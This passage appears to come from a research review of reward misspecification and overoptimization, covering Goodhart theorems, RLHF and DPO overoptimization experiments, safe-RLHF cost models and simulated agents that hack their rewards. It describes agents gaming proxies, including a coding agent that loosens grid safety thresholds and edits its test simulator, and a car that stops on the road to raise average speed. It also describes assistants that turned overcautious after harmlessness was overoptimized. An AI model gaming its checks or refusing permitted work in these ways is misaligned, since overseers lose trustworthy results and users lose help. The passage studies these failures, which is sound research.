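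Critics can also argue that the minimum is not low enough to leave the designer worse off than with no robot at all. If the worst unlisted harm is a few light scratches, full optimization may still be a net benefit. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) summarized the theorem with a similar condition, writing that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if the state space contains an arbitrarily bad region. The meta-review was mostly favorable but included doubts about how well the result applies to current real-world settings.

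Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the agent keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, so it can gain proxy reward only by raising true utility, but it would need to know what those attributes are. In the second, the designer updates the list at regular intervals as the attributes that matter most change, which works only if the agent changes the world slowly relative to how fast the designer reacts. The newsletter's summarizer noted that update frequency matters in this model even when the agent could reverse every change.

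### Where the path turns

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually falls, but they don't show how training leads to this decline. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is found by multiplying each of these frequencies by the reward for that state and action, then adding the results. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the possible policies fill a shape in that space with flat sides and corners.

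An optimizer that follows the steepest path from a point inside the shape first moves straight in the direction of the proxy. If the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise. When the path meets a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side.

After the boundary turns the path, the true reward can either rise or fall. In a two-dimensional example, the proxy and the true reward have equal length and are 40 degrees apart. Before the turn, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and cos 40°, about 0.77, to the true reward. The boundary then turns the path by 60 degrees, so each unit adds 0.5 to the proxy. If the path turns away from the true reward, the angle between them becomes 100 degrees, and each unit lowers the true reward by 0.17. If it turns toward the true reward, the angle becomes 20 degrees, and each unit raises the true reward by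 0.94. A designer who can measure only the proxy can't tell these cases apart, because the proxy rises by 0.5 per unit in both.

Further training along the steepest path brings more turns, and each turn lowers the proxy's gain per unit of distance, so true reward becomes more likely to fall. To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grid worlds and random decision problems, and paired each true reward with proxies at varying distances from it. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That rate depends on how they sampled rewards, so it may not hold for a real list of hazards, which is not a random sample. Still, the experiments show that an imperfect proxy does not always cause true reward to fall, even under strong optimization.

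Their early-stopping method stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. With θ at 40 degrees and a length of 1, the limit is 0.64, so training would stop at the turn in the example. The method prevented the fall in every experiment, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This loss arises because the method stops as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even if most others would keep rising.

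A designer who uses this method with a hazard penalty must know how large θ could be. The true reward is the proxy minus weighted unlisted harm. If the weighted harm vector were as long as the proxy vector and perpendicular to it, θ would be 45 degrees. Bounding θ therefore means bounding how much the unlisted hazards matter. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the bound is too low, the outcome may be as bad as with no early stopping. Expert judgments of the true reward could help estimate θ, but only if the experts notice unlisted harms such as scratched floors.

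A commenter on the accompanying post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, raised an objection that applies directly to unlisted hazards. If a proxy is within δ of the true utility everywhere, the commenter argued, then optimizing it yields a result within 2δ of the best possible. The serious failures occur where the proxy stops being even roughly correct. When the British offered a bounty on dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes no longer showed how many wild ones had been killed. A coauthor of the paper replied that the angle θ gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that ordinary behavior never reaches. Two rewards can therefore agree closely on ordinary behavior and still be far apart by this measure. The angle accounts for cases like snake farming, but a designer who has seen only ordinary behavior will underestimate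 θ.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can look close to the true reward and still lead an agent to the wrong behavior. In its example, a terminal goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long stretch in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct except at an intermediate state, where it is M/20. An agent that maximizes average proxy reward stays there forever. The error is only 5% of the largest reward, but it exceeds the average reward an agent can get by pursuing the goal. The 2δ guarantee still holds, but it is too loose to be useful.

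The case for generalization conflicts with the worst-case assumption behind early stopping, that the true reward could lie in any direction within θ of the proxy. If the same careful movements protect vases and floors, the optimization path may turn toward the true reward at the boundary, and stopping there would lose the benefit. If no profitable workaround exists, the policy that maximizes the proxy may also maximize the true reward. Separately, another reader of the post objected that training language models is probably very different from steepest ascent in this space.

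### The information a safe objective needs

If no proxy is close enough, the designer could try to describe the goal more fully. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information this would take. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, such as a penalty on broken vases. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid and earns reward when outages are few and its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could rule out either trick after seeing it, but there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

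The theorem compares two baselines. An untrained robot falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something worthless. The authors call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between these baselines. For a fully capable agent to stay at or above v on average, its proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

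(1/a) · [v·log₂(v/b) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here b is the value that the best arbitrary goal achieves, plus half its standard deviation, and a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The factor 1/a appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective must also identify alternatives. More alternatives are needed when each is harder to reach.

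With illustrative values of v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a = 0.000001, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitively large figure by assuming that a single safe outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the agent needs millions or billions of them. For the bracketed term to reach even one terabyte at v = 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The theorem is valid either way, but whether it makes a safe objective impractical depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard it is to attain any one of them.

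The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about another. The case for generalization rests on the opposite assumption, that an agent that learns not to break white vases has learned something about blue ones. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within known groups of outcomes, but none between groups, and replaces a with the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that this helps little if outcomes in the same group are equally hard to attain, but that may not be true of broad groups. If a robot can nearly always bring about some outcome in the group "rooms clean, vases and floor intact", then a is close to 1, and with the same v and b the bound falls to about 2.3 bits. The dispute is therefore about whether the agent's categories match the designer's and include a safe group that the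 agent can reliably reach.

Limiting capability is the alternative to adding information. In the paper's model, the agent starts with a uniform mix of the best policies it could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's goals. It then shifts this mix toward higher proxy reward, subject to a KL penalty. The strength of the shift, λ, plays the role of 1/β in the earlier formula. At λ = 0, the agent keeps the harmlessness of the starting mix. As λ rises from zero, true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across these policies. Even a proxy with only a little information can make this covariance positive, so a small amount of optimization can raise true reward above its starting value.

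At high λ, the rare policies that score best dominate the mix, as the bad plan does at n = 10,000. The covariance among the starting policies then no longer predicts the result, so an intermediate λ can be better than either extreme.

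## Experiments: optimizing hard against learned reward models

In theory, true reward can rise under weak optimization and fall under strong optimization. The theorems do not give the strength at which it starts to fall in a real system, but experiments with language models can measure it. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual setup, a one-point lead in score predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the answer. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, though it scores general quality and does not score specific hazards separately.

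### A gold model in place of people

Finding the point where more optimization starts to lower the true reward requires measuring that reward at every level of optimization, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. After training smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, they optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They normalized the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and the gold scores had a standard deviation of one.

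One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a proxy with 12 million parameters, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 answers described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score for a single question varies erratically, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge, which few people would do, and this is a weakness of the method.

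### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. (KL behaves like a squared distance, so its root behaves like a distance.) Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling and

R = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. They fitted the coefficients α and β separately for each method and proxy. This β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.

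The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. It returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out and at four times the KL. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL in nats | Answers compared, n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
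| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The gold score barely changes between 150 and 22,000 answers. An experimenter who stopped in that range would see a plateau and could easily miss that the score later declines.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. Because α/β is in the exponent, small changes in it can shift the peak considerably. With α = 1, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, if β = 0.4, and at d = 10.3, or 106 nats, if β = 0.3. A developer using the formula to decide when to stop would need to know β very precisely.

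Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing runs of up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results of a run with 60,000, about 10 nats. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Half of the hypothesis's claim is about that region.

As the proxy grew, β shrank smoothly, and in reinforcement learning α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a slower decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same 2,000 four times changed nothing.

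### What the coefficients might mean

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to two kinds of Goodhart effect. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. If noise were the only problem, the gold score would also grow in proportion to d, but more slowly, so they attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β, which bends the gold score's curve downward, mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

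This is an interpretation of a fitted curve, and the experiments did not test it. A test would change one cause at a time, for example by adding random errors to the labels, which had none in the main experiments, and checking whether the gap in slopes widened while β stayed the same. The coefficients also cannot separate regressional from causal Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues expect to look the same in their data. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because models of the GPT-3 generation were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

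### Larger policies and KL penalties

The gold scores of the two policy sizes mentioned earlier peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger policy should have overoptimized sooner if a stronger optimizer finds more flaws. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both, and the larger policy's KL grew less over the same number of training steps. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and had less to gain. Gao and colleagues suggest that RLHF may mostly reweight what a policy could already produce, in which case a larger policy starts with a better model of good answers and does not search any harder. They tried only two sizes, but the result counts against any version of the hypothesis that equates model size with optimization strength.

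Surprisingly, the gold score in these runs also depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the KL penalty. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, so it worked like stopping early. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score, which made the policy look better than it was. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. The result fits the hypothesis in one respect, since distance predicted the decline in gold score, but it gives designers little guidance beyond stopping sooner.

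### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats the policy as its own reward model. The implied reward of an answer depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether overoptimization disappears without a separate reward model. The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

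The win rates also rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted about equally well, so the data do not favor either formula.

Model size mattered much more here. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost at once, while the largest, under one of the three methods, hardly declined at all. This may not contradict the earlier result on policy size, because in direct methods the policy is also the proxy, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxies hold up better. The smaller models also relied more on superficial cues, especially answer length. Correcting for length changed the shape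 of the tradeoff but did not remove the overoptimization.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example that resembles an incomplete list of hazards. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the reverse. DPO's loss depends only on the relative odds of those two answers, and it is lowest when they are equally likely. A policy can reach this minimum by giving each of them a 50% chance, or by putting nearly all its probability on the third answer, which appears in no comparison. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible answers, so a policy can shift probability to many answers that were never compared. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

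### How much optimization the data can support

If a proxy fails where its data run out, more data should allow more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much more. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A policy may move K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards, and it learns about them from M comparisons. Its expected gain is then at most

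σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound has two parts. First, picking the best of n answers uses about log n nats and gains roughly σ√(2 log n), and no method that uses K nats can gain more than σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest, so on average those are no better than a random pick. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every compared answer could only choose the best relevant one.

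Once the data are the limit, extra optimization is wasted. Ten times as many comparisons raise the second term by log 10, about 2.3 nats, so ten times the data supports comparing at most ten times as many answers in best-of-n sampling. The guarantee that Aouad and colleagues can construct is weaker because it relies on ranking answers by comparing every pair. M comparisons cover only about √(2M) answers, so ten times the data adds about 1.15 nats. Even at 2.3 nats per tenfold increase, moving from 10 nats to 20 would take 22,000 times as much data.

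The theorem limits how high the gold reward can rise but does not imply that it will fall. In the construction, the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy that maximizes this proxy also maximizes the expected gold reward, so optimizing harder may not raise the expected gold reward but cannot lower it. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires a proxy that rates some answers higher than its data justify. Trained reward models apparently do this often enough to matter.

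Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxies, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, so this result alone is not enough to determine the exact form. The evidence for the square root of log M is stronger for the larger proxies. The trend held when the experimenters added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

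These numbers have limitations. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, and the gains from larger datasets may come as much from more varied prompts as from more comparisons. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and never trained a policy. The peaks could be identified only because a gold model was available.

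### Refreshing and combining reward models

Instead of collecting all the comparisons in advance, a developer can train for a while, have people compare the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues derived what this should achieve. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, and suppose that distances add up and the coefficients stay the same. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together give

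R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the reward model k times adds βd·log k to the predicted true reward. It doesn't change α, so it doesn't reduce the part of the problem that the paper attributes to noise. The formula also predicts a peak that is k times higher and occurs at k times the distance d. This is very optimistic, and the paper expects the prediction to fail when k is large.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and ended below its starting value, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every method they tried. Training each reward model on the comparisons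 from all rounds so far worked best.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy each time and keeping only the improved reward model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the damage from earlier rounds persisted, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Neither variant tests Gao's formula properly, because the formula assumes many short steps. Restarting discards the distance the policy has already moved, and the rounds that continued from the latest policy ran well past their peak gold scores. The practical lesson for designers is to refresh the proxy before the policy overoptimizes it, because a better proxy may not repair the policy afterward.

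*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed another option, pessimism, which means training several reward models and optimizing conservatively wherever they disagree. Wolf and colleagues tried two versions of this on the reward models from successive rounds, averaging their scores and taking the lowest score. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both versions came close to the results from pooled data by the fourth round, but neither eliminated overoptimization.

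### From answer quality to unlisted harm

These experiments support the hypothesis's claim about the shape of the curve. Several groups, using different models and training methods, optimized a policy against an imperfect learned reward model, and the true score rose before it fell.

These proxies failed because they had seen too few examples or were too small to learn the pattern, and more labels reduce that kind of error. The cleaning robot's hazard penalty fails because it omits some hazards, and a million more labels about vases would only make it better at recognizing broken vases. The rate of 2.3 nats per tenfold increase in data applies to how well an agent learns the listed hazards, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for unlisted ones.

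Refreshing has the same limit. In the experiments, the gold model labels each new batch of answers and never overlooks anything that counts toward the gold score, but people who inspect a robot's new behavior will add the floor to the list only if they notice the scratches. Ensembles might do a little better. Reward models trained on the same incomplete labels will have the same omission, so their agreement doesn't show that a behavior is safe. But if the robot damages the floor with a very strange maneuver, the models may disagree about the maneuver, and a pessimistic designer would then discourage it without knowing why it was bad.

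A test of the hypothesis also has to distinguish answers that have become harmful from those that have only become long-winded, and a drop in a single gold score could mean either.

### Learned models of harm

Some developers train a separate model to recognize harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has people judge which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments, then uses both in constrained reinforcement learning. It repeats the labeling and retraining for three rounds, and from the second round on it also searches for prompts that provoke harmful answers. Such a cost model is less specific than a list of hazards, so it may cover harms that nobody named.

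*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the closest case to an overoptimized harm model. Early in that project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any even remotely sensitive question. The developers concluded that they had optimized too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores had risen to the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. The labeling was part of the cause, because workers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the data contained plenty of bad answers and few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

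This is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. Strong optimization made the policies cautious about too many things, so they resembled the inactive robot more than the one that drags the shelf. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, though, because a chatbot loses little reward by refusing when training hardly rewards it for helping, so these policies were under no strong pressure to find a harmful shortcut.

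*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found a similar problem when it compared an automatic toxicity score with human ratings under increasingly strong detoxification methods. Average human ratings improved largely in step with the automatic score. But among the texts that the classifier still marked as highly toxic, people judged far fewer to be so, and this mismatch grew as the intervention got stronger. The experimenters could not tell whether lowering the score further would make the text any less toxic to a human reader. In this case, the proxy became less informative under stronger optimization because it overestimated harm.

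A cost model that reacts to alarming words would produce errors of this kind. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes that criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model and gives examples. In one, Safe RLHF's model scored a harmless answer 0.80, well into the unsafe range, while the paper's own cost model scored it 0.05. Because the paper is promoting a competing model, its choice of examples deserves some caution. An agent trained against a cost model that reacts to alarming words learns to avoid those words. That may reduce harm at first, since harmful answers often contain them, but harder training would also favor politely worded harmful answers if those earned more reward.

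Later methods mostly change how strictly training enforces the learned cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several, including some that constrain the whole distribution of costs and others that replace reinforcement learning with supervised training. Its own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the tradeoff between reward and cost as the model generates text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies pessimism to the cost by requiring training to keep the average cost plus a margin for statistical uncertainty below the limit. The finished policy must then pass a test on data held back from training, and if it fails, the algorithm returns no policy.

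One comparison tested policies on new data under five cost limits, tightening from 0 to −12. Policies trained with Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits, while the pessimistic method met all five. This was a single run, and it measured the listed cost, which Safe RLHF failed to keep within those two limits. The pessimistic method's guarantee covers only the cost model's score, so a policy that finds harmful answers to which the model gives low cost scores passes the test with the same confidence as a harmless policy. The guarantee also assumes that users keep sending the same mix of prompts.

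The same paper used GPT-4 to compare answers in eight categories of harm, including crime, insults and invasions of privacy. The fair test described earlier could use categories like these, training the cost model on some and withholding the others as the unlisted harms.

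## Experiments: simulated agents with more capacity, precision or training

In a simulation, an experimenter can write down the true reward, hide part of it from the agent and compute it after every run. The experimenter can therefore measure harm that the agent's reward leaves out, without a gold model or human raters. In 2022, Pan and colleagues used simulators to study how the true reward changes as agents get better at pursuing a flawed one. Their agents were neural networks, far smaller than current language models, that learned to drive cars or play a video game. The study is still useful because it varied several kinds of optimization strength separately.

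### Nine flawed rewards

The experiments used four settings. In the first, an agent controls some of the cars on a highway, and simulated human drivers control the rest. In the second, the agent tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during an epidemic. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these settings, with three kinds of flaw. Some gave the right terms the wrong weights. Others measured a different quantity from the one the designer cared about, and one measured the right kind of quantity but in only part of the environment.

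| Setting | Proxy reward | Kind of flaw | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Underpenalizes acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Underpenalizes lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Underpenalizes harm to health | Weights | No | No |
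| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Quantity | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Quantity | Yes | No |

In the paper's main example, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merge. Above a certain network size, the agent stops its car instead, because merging slows down the cars on the highway, which are much more numerous.

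An example with invented numbers shows why stopping increases the agent's reward. Suppose 20 cars each have 1,500 meters to travel, and the agent controls one of them. If it merges, everyone drives at 25 meters per second and arrives after a minute. If it stops, the other 19 cars drive at 30 meters per second, and the average speed rises to 28.5 even though one car is standing still. The 19 cars arrive after 50 seconds, but the stopped car never arrives. After an hour, the average time on the road for all 20 cars is 228 seconds and still growing.

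Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, meaning that beyond some threshold of capability, the agent's behavior changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. (In the geometric account of training, one reason for such a drop is that the path of steepest ascent can turn abruptly at a boundary.) A designer who tested only small networks would have seen cars merging properly and had no trend to extrapolate. The paper therefore also proposes detecting aberrant policies as a research task and offers several simple detectors.

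It is less clear why network size mattered here. Even the smallest network can learn to brake all the time, so a larger network was not needed to represent the harmful behavior. Size probably affected which policy training found. This is another reason not to treat size as a direct measure of optimization strength.

### An unlisted political cost

The highway proxy contains no hazard penalty. One epidemic proxy is closer to the cleaning robot example, because it penalizes infections and strict distancing rules but omits political cost, which the true reward also penalizes.

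Agents with larger networks introduced restrictions much sooner than those with smaller ones. Acting early kept intensive care use low and meant the rules never had to become as strict, but it was politically unpopular because there were still few visible signs of disease. The larger agents therefore reduced both listed harms by increasing the unlisted one, as the hypothesis predicts for a strong optimizer.

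There are two reasons for caution. First, early restrictions count as a failure only if the designer gives enough weight to political cost, and many public health officials would presumably have preferred the larger agents' policy. Second, the experiment compares large and small agents trained on the same proxy, with no control agent trained without the listed costs. It can test whether unlisted harm grows with optimization strength, but it can't show whether the penalty on infections generalized at low strength and made the small agents any more careful about political cost.

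### The proxies that stayed benign

Four of the nine proxies did not lower true reward as the agents became more capable, and they matter as much for the hypothesis as the other five. Three of these four had the right terms but weighted them incorrectly, underpenalizing acceleration, harm to health or jerky movement.

A wrong weight can be harmless if the error is small. Suppose that driving more aggressively, by an amount x, saves time worth 4x and burns fuel worth x². The true reward is 4x − x², which peaks at 4 when x = 2. If the proxy counts only three quarters of the fuel cost, it is highest at x = 2.67, where the true reward is still 3.56. An agent that starts at x = 0 gains nearly everything the designer wanted, however hard it optimizes. If the proxy counts only half the fuel cost, the agent ends at x = 4, where the true reward is zero. If it counts only a quarter, the agent ends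 at x = 8, where the true reward is −32.

In the limiting case, the proxy omits fuel entirely and becomes 4x, so only the car's physical limits stop the agent from driving more aggressively. The same applies to an unlisted hazard, because its weight in the proxy is also zero.

The nine results roughly fit this pattern. True reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights and for four of the five that measured the wrong quantity or too small an area. With so few cases, all chosen by the experimenters, this is only weak evidence that a designer who lists a hazard but misjudges its importance is safer than one who leaves it out.

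The fourth benign proxy included a penalty for shooting in Riverraid. Of the nine proxies, it looks most like a hazard penalty because it penalizes one specific action. Larger networks did not exploit this penalty at the expense of the true reward. But Pan and colleagues compared only the overall proxy and true rewards, so the result does not show whether agents that shot less also flew more carefully.

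At least one of the benign verdicts is questionable. For the detection task, the paper classifies individual policies as acceptable or problematic, and it classifies as problematic 7 of 10 policies trained on a misweighted highway-merge reward, apparently the one that underpenalizes acceleration. A proxy may produce many bad policies without true reward falling as the networks grow, for example if the small networks' policies are bad too. The benign label is therefore evidence about the trend, but much weaker evidence about how good the policies were.

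### More precision, better information, longer training

Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size and used the other measures of strength as checks, each in one setting. In the traffic simulation, they let the agent choose its acceleration more precisely. The proxy reward stayed about the same, while the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, they gave the agent better information about infections by increasing the rate of random testing. The proxy reward again showed no clear change, and the true reward fell slightly.

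These two results do not fit well with a simple account in which stronger agents trade true reward for proxy reward. The more precise drivers did not score higher on the proxy, so by that measure they had not optimized it any better. They reached the same score in a different way that was worse for the designer, who could not have detected the difference from the proxy alone.

In Riverraid, the experimenters varied training time. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, but the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which also appeared in the experiments on learned reward models.

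The result seems to contradict the table, which lists a Riverraid proxy with the same flaw as benign. The appendix does not discuss the discrepancy, but the table's classification most likely refers to network size alone, since the appendix plots true reward against network size and not training time. Consistent with this, the abstract of a 2021 workshop version lists network size, action resolution and observation noise as measures of capability, but does not mention training time. Pan and colleagues may have added the training experiment later without revising the classification.

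If that explanation is right, the same flawed reward was harmless when the network grew and harmful when training continued. A designer who finds a penalty safe on one measure of optimization strength cannot assume it will be safe on another.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply poor ones by measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, both early in training and when the proxy reward was highest. In most of the cases they checked, the correlation was clearly positive, even where agents hacked the reward. It was negative in the highway merge, so the paper's most vivid example also had the least reasonable proxy.

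### SafeLife and harm that no reward mentions

SafeLife, by Wainwright and Eckersley, directly tests whether agents avoid harm that their reward doesn't penalize. An agent moves around a grid of living and dead cells and can add or remove cells next to it. On some boards it earns points for creating patterns in marked places, and on others for removing red cells. Most boards also contain green patterns, which are fragile and don't affect the reward. Some contain yellow patterns, which random generators keep renewing.

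The safety score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. It treats cells as piles of earth and measures how much earth one would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. Because the patterns keep changing, the score averages over the 1,000 steps after the agent finishes.

The baseline agents, trained with no safety penalty, became competent within two million steps. After an early fall in side effects, they kept getting faster and better at the task without doing any less damage. Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the remaining damage to the agents' mistakes and to rewards that often conflicted with safety. On one type of board, for example, it is much easier to walk through a fragile green pattern than through a yellow one that keeps growing back. An agent taking the faster route therefore damages the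 green pattern, although only the yellow one would recover. Longer training should reduce mistakes but reinforce such shortcuts, and these opposing effects may explain why the damage stayed level.

The next table shows how penalizing changed cells affected results on boards where the agent had to remove red cells near a generator. In the last two columns, 1 is the greatest possible disruption. Yellow cells change at random, so an agent that never touches them still scores about 0.1 for yellow cells.

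| Penalty per changed cell | Share of task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disruption of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The smallest penalty reduced green damage by less than a fifth, but it raised yellow disruption from the level of an agent that leaves the cells alone to nearly the maximum. The agents also took an average of 988 steps instead of 131. At the largest penalty, both kinds of damage were minimal because the agents did almost nothing.

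The penalty worked better on boards without generators. Where the agent had to create patterns, a penalty of 1 reduced green damage from 0.35 to 0.21, while task completion fell only from 0.48 to 0.42. Damage per unit of completed work fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Doubling the penalty reduced damage to 0.13, but completion fell to 0.27 and damage per unit of work hardly changed, so the agents were doing less work rather than working more carefully. Where the agent had to remove patterns, damage per unit of work kept falling, from 0.36 with no penalty to 0.27 with a penalty of 1 and 0.19 with a penalty of 2.

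In a navigation task where the agent only had to reach an exit, even a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of successful runs from 64% to 6.7%. Green damage rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.65.

These results do not test the hypothesis about optimization strength, because all the agents had the same kind of network and Wainwright and Eckersley report the penalized agents' results only at the end of training. A curve over training time would have been hard to interpret anyway, since they raised the penalty gradually during training. An agent would have been both better trained and more heavily penalized at four million steps than at one million.

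### Penalizing lost options

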